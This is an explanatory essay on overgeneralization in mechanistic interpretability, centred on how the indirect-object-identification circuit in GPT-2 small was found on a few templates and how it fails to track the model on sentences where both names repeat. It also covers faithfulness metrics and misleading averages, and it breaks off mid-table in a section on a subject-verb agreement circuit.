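# Overgeneralizing from circuits found on single prompts

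## How a circuit is found, and on which prompts

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside neural networks. Much of its work on language models looks for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a given task, such as comparing two numbers or working out which of two people in a sentence receives a gift. Researchers look for circuits by running the model on prompts, and they usually choose prompts that are easy to control. Some study a single prompt, while others write a few templates, which are fixed sentence frames with slots for names, places and objects, and fill the slots to make as many prompts as they need.

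The resulting explanation is often about the task as a whole, which covers far more sentences than a handful of templates. Researchers overgeneralize when they present such an explanation as true of prompts on which it fails or hasn't been tested. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), researchers usually define a capability by a dataset of prompts that exercise it, and they count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. This standard allows overgeneralization because it doesn't require testing the circuit on prompts outside the dataset.

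### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A further step turns the logits into probabilities. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain two kinds of component.

The **residual stream** is the list of numbers that a transformer keeps at each token position. It starts as a representation of the token itself, and every component then reads from it and adds its own output to it. Barez and colleagues write the step for layer ℓ as

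h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

so that the final state is the starting representation plus everything the components have added on the way. Researchers rely on this additive structure whenever they ask what one component contributed, or swap that contribution for something else.

An **attention head** moves information between token positions. At each position, the head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, reads mostly from those with high weight, and writes a transformed copy of what it read into the stream at the current position. The query and key matrices determine where the head reads, and the value and output matrices determine what it writes.

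An **MLP layer** (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the contents of the stream at each position separately, so it cannot move information from one word to another. Researchers often find that it retrieves facts or builds new information from what the heads have brought in.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 117 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers name each head by its layer and number, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

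### Ablation, patching and the logit difference

To test whether a component matters for a task, researchers ablate it, meaning they replace its output with something uninformative and see how the answer changes. The result depends on the replacement. Zero is the simplest, but later components may depend on the output's usual level, in which case a zero disrupts the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on one other prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that these two methods delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. If every prompt is a sentence about giving, the information that somebody is giving something survives the ablation, so a circuit doesn't need to include the components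 that supply it.

In activation patching, a researcher copies an internal value from a run on one prompt into a run on another. For example, the clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the corrupted prompt might be the same sentence with other names. If copying a component's value from the corrupted run into the clean run spoils the answer, the component was necessary for it. If copying the value from the clean run into the corrupted run brings the answer back, the component was sufficient to restore it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a practical guide, stresses that these two results are not interchangeable and recommends using a range of corrupted prompts because each gives different information. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) go further in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, arguing that the corrupted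 prompt largely defines the task. If one of the names is replaced with a random name, the experiment measures how the model picks the right name over a random one, which is narrower than how it comes to produce the name at all.

Researchers commonly measure the size of these effects with the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. For the prompt above, it is logit(Mary) − logit(John). A positive value means the model gives Mary a higher probability than John, and a value of 3.56 means Mary's probability is about 35 times John's. Researchers prefer logits to probabilities here because the effects of different components roughly add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference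 partly because it can reveal components that work against the right answer.

### Faithfulness

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they test it by ablating everything outside it and running what is left. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. As a ratio it is

faithfulness = logit difference of the circuit ÷ logit difference of the full model

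with both values averaged over a set of prompts. Mueller and colleagues first subtract from each the logit difference of a model with every component ablated, so that 0 means that the circuit has recovered nothing.

The ideal value is 1, where the circuit favours the right answer exactly as strongly as the model does. A value of 0.6 means that the circuit lacks something that helps. A value of 1.4 is as much of a mismatch as 0.6, because the circuit favours the right answer too strongly, leaving out something that weakens that preference in the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two separate scores. Their performance ratio is higher for circuits that do the task well, while their circuit-model distance adds up the deviation from 1 on either side and is best at 0. The distance is the relevant score for judging whether an explanation is true of the model.

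Faithfulness is usually a ratio of averages, so a circuit that overshoots the full model's performance on half the prompts and undershoots it on the other half can still score near 1.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Their task was indirect-object identification (IOI), in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They chose it because it is real language but can be solved by a simple algorithm. Other researchers still use it, partly for convenience. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and results can be compared with existing literature.

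The algorithm that Wang and colleagues ascribe to GPT-2 small has three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop the name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Their circuit for it contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. The table follows the example sentence.

| Class of head | Heads | Acts at | Reads from | What it passes on |
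|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | the word after the first "John" | the first "John" | a record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | the first "John" | a signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | the word after the first "John" | the same signal, by way of the Previous Token Heads |
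| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the last word, "to" | the second "John" | information that turns the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the last word | "Mary" | a copy of "Mary", which raises its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | the last word | "Mary" | the opposite: a lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | the last word | varies from head to head | little until the Name Movers are ablated, then a copy of "Mary" |

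Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. Their main tool, path patching, runs the model on an IOI prompt but replaces one head's output along chosen paths with its output on a version of the sentence containing three unrelated names. They found three heads that directly caused a high logit for "Mary". On average, these heads place 0.59 of their attention on that name. To test whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues put other names through their value and output matrices. They called the heads Name Movers because the name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.

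The next step was to ask what makes a Name Mover read from "Mary" and ignore "John". Path patching into the Name Movers' queries pointed to the four S-Inhibition Heads, and path patching into the values of those heads pointed to the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads. Wang and colleagues then took apart what the S-Inhibition Heads transmit. They patched in outputs from altered sentences that scrambled or reversed either the identity of the repeated name or the place where it first stood. Let P be 1 for the original position and −1 for a reversed one, and T be 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for a reversed one. The logit difference was then close to

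2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

with a mean error of 7% of the normal value. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name itself, which is more specific than the three-step algorithm, where nothing is said about position. It also makes one wonder about sentences that arrange the names in some other way.

Wang and colleagues discovered the Backup Name Movers unexpectedly. When they ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because these other heads took over the copying. Ablation can therefore change the mechanism that researchers are using it to study.

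Wang and colleagues report faithfulness as the gap between the model's average logit difference and the circuit's. The model's is 3.56 and the circuit's is 0.46 lower, so the circuit recovers 87%, or 0.87 as a ratio. The ratio can also exceed 1. Removing the two Negative Name Movers from the circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, which is 1.14 times the model's. Judged by performance alone, the smaller circuit would be better, even though it lacks two heads that the model uses.

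A good score did not show that the circuit was complete. A smaller circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. So Wang and colleagues also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. The smaller circuit clearly failed. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed heads at random or a class at a time, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. The circuit therefore misses some of what GPT-2 small does on these sentences. It also leaves out the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues kept running throughout. The model could no longer do the task with every MLP layer after the first ablated.

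### The fifteen templates

All of these figures are averages over prompts from 15 templates. One template, when filled in, reads "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". All 15 introduce two people joined by "and", name one of them again, and break off after the word "to". In 13 of them, that person gives something, or wants or decides to. In the other two, the pair have had an argument and one says something to the other. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects come from a short list of common words. Every name, place and object is a single token, so that positions line up across prompts.

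Each template comes in two name orders. If A is the right answer and B the repeated name, then "Mary and John … John gave a drink to (Mary)" has the order ABBA, and "John and Mary … John gave a drink to (Mary)" has the order BABA. Using both orders prevents a rule such as "output the first name" from succeeding.

Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small on 100,000 of these prompts, and it scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them. The prompts cover many names but few sentence patterns. Mueller and colleagues, who generated 40,000 IOI prompts for their benchmark, hold back some names and objects for a private test set to check generalization, but substituting new names and objects changes the prompts very little.

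The faithfulness score also depends on the templates. Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated head's output with its average over sentences with three different names. They averaged within each template separately, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. Every ablated head therefore still supplied the grammar of the template being tested, so the score of 0.87 measures how well the circuit picks out a name when the rest of the model already contains the sentence frame.

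Wang and colleagues specify their circuit as heads at particular positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) lists the five positions that all the templates share: the indirect object, the first mention of the subject, the word after it, the second mention of the subject, and the end of the prompt. If a sentence lacks one of these or contains it twice, it is not obvious where the circuit should act. Automatic methods, which score every connection in the model by its effect on the output, commonly avoid this problem by adding up each connection's scores over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues show for IOI in GPT-2 small that a connection's positive effect at one position can then cancel its negative effect at another, so that the method misses the connection.

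### Attribution graphs and agents

Attribution graphs are a newer kind of analysis that starts from even fewer prompts. Each graph shows the features and links that contributed to one output on one prompt, and it describes only that output. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Researchers usually draw the graph using a more readable substitute for the model's MLP layers.

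For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent to analyze circuits. The agent is a language model that chooses and runs experiments through tools over several steps. It receives 20 prompts for a task, a list of the components already known to belong to the circuit, and tools for patching activations and inspecting attention. It returns a short description of each component's role in the task, and a language model then groups the components whose roles match.

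Researchers choose the prompts before they look for a circuit, whether they use 20 or 100,000. Wang and colleagues found their circuit on 15 sentence frames in two name orders. They went outside these templates once, by adding a sentence that mentions Mary a second time, and GPT-2 small then favoured the wrong name in 23% of cases. But they tested only the model this way and left the circuit's behaviour on such sentences for later work, so it is unclear which other prompts the circuit holds on.

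## What a finding on one prompt can support

The scope of a claim about a circuit is the set of inputs on which researchers say the claim holds. Suppose a researcher runs GPT-2 small on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", ablates one attention head, and sees the logit difference fall. The researcher could make any of four claims, each covering more prompts than the one before it.

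| Scope | Claim | Prompts that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This prompt | The head helps the model choose "Mary" in this sentence | The same sentence |
| This template | It helps with any names, place and object in this frame | The frame with other words in its slots |
| This task in any wording | It helps whenever the model works out who receives something | Paraphrases, longer sentences, other word orders |
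| The model's behaviour in general | It picks out names wherever it is active | Ordinary text and other tasks |

The experiment tested only the claim about this prompt. The wider claims may also be true, but they need evidence from the prompts they cover.

It isn't always clear which prompts belong to a task. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) informally describe a task as a collection of prompts that a person can handle with a single algorithm. Alternatively, they suggest defining a task as the collection of prompts that engage the same circuit. Under that definition, a circuit always holds across its whole task, but researchers would still have to test many wordings to find out which prompts the task includes.

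Papers often leave the scope of their findings unstated. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the language of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. They judged that readers could interpret roughly half of the claims as stronger than the evidence supports. One common pattern was to state a finding from a single set of prompts as if it applied more broadly. This was a pilot study, and its result depends on how strongly one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

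### What an intervention shows

A language model computes the same logits every time it runs on the same prompt. A researcher can therefore run a prompt twice, change one component's output in the second run, and attribute any difference in the logits to that change. This makes one prompt enough to support a causal claim about that prompt. Doctors need many patients to estimate a drug's effect because they can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

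A result on one prompt doesn't by itself extend to other prompts, because a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is computing, which changes with the input. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If a change to the model's activations would have made it refuse a particular prompt, this supports a claim only about that run. Researchers who make the same change on many prompts and average the results can claim an effect under the conditions they tested, but not on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around refusals).

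Even on a single prompt, an intervention may not reveal what a component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance, meaning that changing a component changes the behaviour, from causal role, the operation the component performs. Suppose a head attends to "Mary" in the sentence above, and ablating it lowers the logit for "Mary". The head might be selecting the name that occurs once, the first name, the woman's name, or the second word of the prompt, and the results fit all four descriptions. Swapping the two names at the start would rule out the first name and the second word. Making Mary the giver would then separate the woman's name from the name that occurs once.

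A claim about a component's role implies a prediction about what the component would do on other prompts. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation and deriving predictions that would distinguish it from alternatives. They also note that compensation for an ablated head, such as the Backup Name Movers provide, varies in size across inputs. A head that seems unimportant on one prompt may matter on another where the compensation is weaker.

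### What can change with the input

A model may solve the same task in two prompt formats without using the same circuit for both. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish between a model that reuses the same components, one whose components behave differently, and one that uses other components entirely. The circuit may also keep its components and gain connections, which makes four possible outcomes. For the IOI circuit, they would look like this:

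1. Nothing changes. The same heads pass the same information along the same connections, as one would expect if "store" became "park".
2. The circuit gains connections. If the sentence mentions Mary a second time, the Duplicate Token Heads have another repeated name to detect, and connections from that word may start to matter.
3. The same heads send each other different information. In another wording, the S-Inhibition Heads might transmit more about the repeated name than about its position.
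4. Other components do the work. A different set of heads might find the recipient in a passive sentence, for example.

Researchers need different tests to tell these outcomes apart. Comparing lists of components shows when other components have taken over, but it misses changes in the information the same components exchange. Measuring the old circuit's faithfulness on new prompts can show that something has changed, but not what. Tracing a new circuit can make the change look larger than it is, because several circuits may fit the same data. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found circuits with different connections that appeared to perform the same computation.

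The consequences also depend on how abstract the claim is. Hu and colleagues cite research in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the components implementing it changed. If that happened between two wordings of a prompt, it could still be true that GPT-2 small drops the repeated name, but not that head 9.9 copies the remaining one. Researchers have found mechanisms that differ between prompts, so it isn't safe to assume any of the four outcomes.

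### How many prompts a wider claim needs

Suppose that a circuit fails on a fraction f of the prompts within a claim's scope, given some cut-off for faithfulness that separates a pass from a failure. If a researcher draws n of those prompts independently and at random, the probability that the circuit passes on all of them is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f at which this probability falls to 5%. Setting (1 − f)^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives

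f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random prompts, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |

A circuit's success on one random prompt rules out very little, because a circuit that fails on 95% of prompts would still succeed on a random one 1 time in 20. A single-prompt study provides even less evidence, because the researcher used that prompt to find the circuit, so the study includes no independent test of it.

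The formula also requires independent draws, and prompts from one template are not independent samples of possible wordings. Suppose a researcher fills one template in 200 ways and the circuit passes every time. If the researcher chose the fillings at random, the failure rate for other fillings of that template is probably below 1.5%. But all 200 prompts share one sentence frame, so they count as a single draw for a claim about wordings. If the circuit depends on something about that frame, it will pass on all of them for the same reason, and another 200 would add no information about other frames. Wu and colleagues found that circuits traced separately on prompts from the same template were highly similar in most cases, as one would expect if the template largely determines the circuit.

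Single-template datasets are fairly common. One example is the greater-than task, in which a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues used 500 of these prompts to find a circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. Every prompt has the same number of tokens, with the same meaning at each position, which makes it easy to combine scores across prompts but also means that the dataset contains only one wording.

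Using more templates helps, but only if they represent the wordings that the claim covers. If Wang and colleagues had drawn their 15 IOI templates at random from all such sentences, and their circuit had passed on every one, it could still have failed on up to 18% of wordings. But they wrote the templates themselves, and researchers tend to write sentences that the model handles well and that line up word for word. A circuit may be most likely to hold on sentences like these. The failure rate on other wordings could be higher or lower than 18%, and we can't use the formula to determine which.

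Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, raises the same problem about models. Researchers study a few models and want to draw conclusions about many, but it is unclear what a representative sample of language models would be. Trott mentions prompts only in a note, as another source of variation that would make the relevant population even harder to define.

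Wu and colleagues argue that the space of possible templates is effectively unbounded, so it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task. This is a good objection to claims about every wording, but it is weaker against claims about most wordings because the bound on the failure rate doesn't depend on how many wordings exist. If a researcher drew 59 sentences at random from a large collection of ordinary text in which someone receives something, and the circuit passed on all 59, that would support a failure rate below about 5% for sentences in that collection. The difficult part is finding a suitable collection and applying the circuit to sentences that don't line up.

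### Averages that mislead

Automatic methods usually score each connection on many prompts, average the scores, and keep the connections with the highest averages. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) points out that this assumes, without testing, that all the prompts involve the same computation. The procedure returns one circuit even if the model uses two.

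Here is an invented illustration. A model uses mechanism A on 60% of prompts and mechanism B on the other 40%, and the two have no heads in common. Each head has an effect of 1 on the prompts where the model uses it and 0 elsewhere. The average effects are then

heads in A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

heads in B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

A researcher who keeps only heads with an average effect above 0.5 will keep all of set A and delete all of set B, even though B's heads matter as much on their prompts as A's do on theirs. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 would keep both sets, but the resulting circuit would combine two mechanisms that the model never uses together.

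High faithfulness doesn't show that a model uses a single mechanism, because a circuit that combines several can also score well. Rai and colleagues traced one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on an equal mix of two tasks, addition and recalling which object was in which box. The circuit traced on addition alone had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task, so the tasks seem to rely on different mechanisms. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, compared with 0.60 for the circuit traced on the box task alone. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the box circuit, and 28% were in both.

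Adding scores over positions within a prompt causes a related error. Haklay and colleagues note that a connection with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they ranked connections by their summed effects and then by their largest effect at any position. The two lists of the top 1% differed by 17.5%, while lists made by the same method from different subsets of the data differed by 3.6%.

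Averages can also distort the evaluation of a finished circuit. In another invented illustration, the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on every prompt, while the circuit has 5 on half of the prompts and 1 on the rest:

| Prompts | Model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 3.5 | 5 | 1.43 |
| Second half | 3.5 | 1 | 0.29 |
| All | 3.5 | 3 | 0.86 |

When the circuit is scored separately on each prompt, its score is on average 0.57 away from the ideal value of 1, even though its overall score of 0.86 is only 0.14 away. The circuit does not recover 86% of the model's preference on any of the prompts.

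Real circuits can also look much worse on particular prompts than they do on average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) examined the IOI circuit and a circuit for completing docstrings, the comments that describe a piece of Python code. Both circuits performed far worse on their worst inputs than on average, even when those inputs came from the original task. Some failures followed a pattern, such as those of the IOI circuit in romantic contexts.

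Reporting faithfulness for each prompt would expose such failures, but the ratio can mislead when the model's own effect is small. If the model's effect on a prompt is 0.05 and the circuit's is 0.30, the ratio is 6 even though the gap is only 0.25. Wu and colleagues found that the most extreme scores usually came from prompts on which the model's own effect was close to zero. Reporting the gap alongside the ratio helps. In the illustration above, the model's value is 3.5 throughout, so a small denominator can't explain the poor scores.

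### Reasons to expect reuse

Starting with one prompt is reasonable if the claim is limited to that prompt. A researcher can study the prompt in detail, form a hypothesis about each component, and then choose more prompts to test those hypotheses. One prompt can also refute a general claim, such as the claim that a head always copies names, if it provides a clear counterexample.

A model uses the same weights on every prompt, so a head that can copy "Mary" in one sentence has the same value and output matrices in the next. Wang and colleagues put other names through the Name Movers' matrices and learned something about those heads that didn't depend on the wording of the sentence. Nainani and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they write that there is no prior expectation for a circuit to generalize, because researchers usually extract and evaluate it on one specific set of prompts.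 However, where a head reads from does depend on the prompt. Shared weights are also a reason for caution, because GPT-2 small has only 144 heads for all the text it processes, and one head may do different jobs in different places.

There is some direct evidence that models reuse components across examples of the same task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks and five models, keeping the top 10% of components each time. Components that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit with one tracing method and 78.4% with another. Under the first method, components that appeared in every example's circuit made up 38.5% on average. Individual neurons inside the MLP layers recurred far less, with a median of about 4%.

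A component that matters on one example is therefore likely to matter on many others from the same dataset, so it is worth looking for it in those examples. But the overlap between their circuits doesn't show that the component has the same role in each, and much of that overlap comes from MLP layers that also appear in the circuits for unrelated tasks.

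## Experiments that run a known circuit on altered prompts

A researcher can test a circuit's scope by keeping the circuit fixed, changing the prompts, and checking whether the isolated circuit still behaves like the full model. In 2024, Nainani and colleagues noted that few studies had done this in any depth. Earlier teams had tested their circuits for arithmetic and the greater-than task on other prompt formats, but mostly qualitatively. Nainani and colleagues' study was an early attempt at a quantitative test. It covers only the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small, a model released five years earlier.

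### Sentences in which both names repeat

New prompts are most useful when the explanation makes a prediction about them that could easily be wrong. The three-step IOI algorithm drops the name that occurs twice, so it needs exactly one of the two names to repeat. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts that should cause errors by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, so that both names repeat. The average logit difference between the correct and wrong names fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of prompts on which the wrong name had the higher logit rose from 0.7% to 23.4%.

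The added sentence also makes the prompt longer, which might have lowered the score by itself. A control used the same templates but put the giver's name in the middle sentence, so that John occurred three times and Mary once. The logit difference was 3.64, slightly higher than on the original prompts, and the error rate was 0.4%, so the drop comes from the second "Mary" and not from the extra length.

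This counts in favour of the circuit, because Wang and colleagues used it to predict a weakness in the model, though they concede that somebody could have found such simple sentences without it. But the algorithm would drop both names on these prompts and have nothing left to output, whereas the model still chose correctly on about three in four. They also saw the S-Inhibition Heads attending to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which their analysis of those heads doesn't cover.

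Nainani and colleagues went on to run the circuit itself on sentences like these, using 200 prompts of each of three kinds:

- **Original:** the usual IOI sentence, in which only "John" repeats
- **DoubleIO:** the same sentence with "Mary was happy" added after "store", so that each name occurs twice
- **TripleIO:** the DoubleIO sentence with "Mary sat on a bench" added as well, so that "Mary" occurs three times

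IO stands for indirect object, and the right answer is always "Mary". The variants are Wang and colleagues' 15 templates with one or two short clauses added, so they closely resemble the original prompts. None of them uses the passive voice or includes a third person, for example.

On both variants, the algorithm removes both names and has none left to output. For TripleIO, Nainani and colleagues expect the circuit to suppress "Mary" because it is repeated most, and to output "John". This prediction goes slightly beyond the published algorithm, which removes every repeated name without ranking them by number of repeats.

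The circuit did neither of these things:

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit minus model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | −0.365 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | +0.604 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | +1.947 | 2.586 |

Each extra "Mary" weakens the full model's preference for the correct answer. The isolated circuit's output hardly changes, and its preference for "Mary" is slightly stronger on TripleIO than on the original prompts. The gap between circuit and model is also more than five times as large on TripleIO as on the original prompts, so the faithfulness of 2.586 can't be attributed to a small denominator. Judging the circuit by performance alone would suggest that it works best on TripleIO, even though it resembles the model least there.

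The two studies differ on how hard such sentences are for the model. With "Mary" mentioned twice, its logit difference was 1.23 in Wang and colleagues' study and 2.118 in Nainani and colleagues', so the wording of the added material seems to matter a good deal. Nainani and colleagues also write that the model predicts the right name about 89% of the time on DoubleIO. They seem to have converted the average logit difference into a probability, since 1 ÷ (1 + e^−2.118) is 0.89. That figure shouldn't be compared with Wang and colleagues' 23.4%, which is a share of prompts.

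### S2 hacking

The circuit does well on these prompts because the test gives it the answer. Nainani and colleagues call the effect S2 hacking, after their label for the second mention of the subject, which is the second "John" in the example. On a DoubleIO prompt it works like this:

1. In the full model, the heads that detect repeats are active at every word. They register that "Mary" has occurred before and, a few words later, that "John" has too.
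2. The published circuit includes these heads only at the second "John". The original templates had no second "Mary", so nobody could have found a connection starting there.
3. To test the circuit, the researcher ablates every path outside it. This removes the signal that "Mary" repeats and leaves the signal that "John" repeats.
4. The S-Inhibition Heads therefore receive a repeat signal for "John" alone, and they turn the Name Movers away from "John".
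5. The Name Movers copy "Mary", which is correct.

The full model processes two repeated names, while the isolated circuit receives information about only one repetition, always that of the wrong answer. The circuit would still pick Mary, the correct answer, however many times a sentence mentioned her.

To locate the effect, Nainani and colleagues divided each head's attention to the token that leads to the right answer by its attention to the one that leads to the wrong answer. For Duplicate Token Head 3.0, this ratio is close to 1 in the full model, so the head attends to the two repeated names about equally, but the ratio is well above 1 in the circuit. Induction Heads 5.5 and 5.9 show the same shift. The ratio for S-Inhibition Head 8.6 rises from about 1 to more than 2.

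S-Inhibition Heads 7.3 and 7.9, by contrast, attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which probably explains why GPT-2 small usually gets these sentences right. Duplicate Token Heads 0.1 and 0.10 behave almost identically in the circuit and the full model.

Faithfulness scores generally depend on the ablation method, but the specific problem here is that the new sentences contain a position that Wang and colleagues' definition of the circuit doesn't mention. Nainani and colleagues followed the definition strictly and ablated the heads at that position. They could instead have let the repeat-detecting heads act wherever a name repeats, which is arguably what Wang and colleagues intended. Their next experiment comes close to this.

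### The circuits found on the variants

Nainani and colleagues restored the ablated paths from one word at a time. Restoring the paths from the second "Mary" brought the circuit closest to the model on DoubleIO. Restoring paths from the first "Mary" made little difference, and restoring paths from other words made the match worse. On TripleIO, restoring the paths from both extra mentions gave the best match.

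They then repeated Wang and colleagues' path patching on the variants, searching the whole model for important heads. The same Name Movers had the largest direct effect on the output, and the same four S-Inhibition Heads had the largest effect on the Name Movers. The earlier heads also recurred, but they now passed on additional information from the extra mentions of "Mary", which lowered the score for the right answer.

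| | Original | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Connections | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Heads shared with the original circuit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Connections shared with the original circuit | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 1.621 | 0.974 |
| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Each new circuit contains all 110 original connections plus 10 or 20 more, so the percentages for connections are 92% (110 of 120) and 85% (110 of 130). Nainani and colleagues started from the original circuit and added to it instead of searching for each new circuit independently, which favours a high overlap. The path patching is better evidence of reuse, since it could have revealed new heads and didn't. Nainani and colleagues describe these checks for five of the seven classes of head, leaving out the Backup and Negative Name Movers.

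The new connections bring the circuit much closer to the model on TripleIO, where the gap shrinks from 1.947 to 0.253. On DoubleIO the gap shrinks only slightly, as the original circuit overshot the model by 0.604 and the new one undershoots it by 0.497. The evidence for the new DoubleIO circuit therefore comes mainly from path patching rather than from its faithfulness.

### Whether the circuit generalized

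Nainani and colleagues conclude that the IOI circuit generalizes surprisingly well. They have good evidence that GPT-2 small uses the same heads when both names repeat. The original circuit, found on 15 templates, would therefore have been a useful guide to which heads to examine.

The same results also show that neither the published algorithm nor the published circuit accurately predicts how GPT-2 small responds to TripleIO prompts. The algorithm gives no answer on these sentences, although the model usually gives the right one. The circuit errs in the opposite direction, producing its answer with much higher confidence than the model does. A researcher who relied on either would be badly misled, even though a TripleIO prompt only adds two short clauses to a sentence from the original study.

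I think the less favourable conclusion is right for Wang and colleagues' claim, which was about an algorithm and a circuit that implements it. Only the list of heads and, roughly, what each does carried over. One can repair the explanation by allowing the repeat-detecting heads to act at any repeated name, but then it must also explain how the model chooses between two repeated names, and nobody has explained that yet.

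Nainani and colleagues offer a candidate explanation. On DoubleIO prompts, both the model and the new circuit do better when Mary comes first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store". They trace this to Previous Token Head 2.2, which performs its usual function mostly for whichever person the sentence names first. The direction of the effect is puzzling, because a better record of Mary's first mention should make it easier for later heads to detect that "Mary" repeats, which works against the right answer. They leave a fuller study of the head's selectivity to future work.

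The model could also be following a simpler rule of avoiding the most recently repeated name. The prompts don't rule this out, because the giver is the last person named before the answer in every template, original or altered. A sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink that Mary had ordered to" would help to distinguish this rule from avoiding the giver, since John is still the giver but "Mary" is now the last name to repeat.

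### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

A more recent study, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), had much better results with a different task. It described how Pythia-1b, a language model with 16 layers of eight attention heads each, makes a verb agree with its subject. The model should prefer "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

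Yao and colleagues found the circuit on 400 pairs of sentences from one template, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". It consists of one attention head and 18 individual neurons inside the MLP layers. Ten neurons act at the subject and respond to plural nouns. The head, 13.7, carries this information to the last word before the verb, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the scores of the verb forms. They selected some candidates by hand and don't claim that the circuit is complete, since a second head also carries some of the signal.

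Their measure differs from faithfulness. They leave the whole model running, copy the circuit's activations from the plural sentence into the singular one (or the reverse), and see how far the preferred verb changes. Let the agreement gap be the log of the probability of the original sentence's verb divided by that of the other sentence's verb. Then

sufficiency = (gap before copying − gap after copying) ÷ (gap before copying − gap on the other sentence)

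On the original template the three gaps are 3.48, −2.30 and −3.48, so copying the circuit's activations produces 5.78 ÷ 6.96, or 83%, of the change in the gap that changing the subject would produce. When this percentage is below about 50%, the model still prefers the verb it started with.

| Change to the prompt | Example | Sufficiency |
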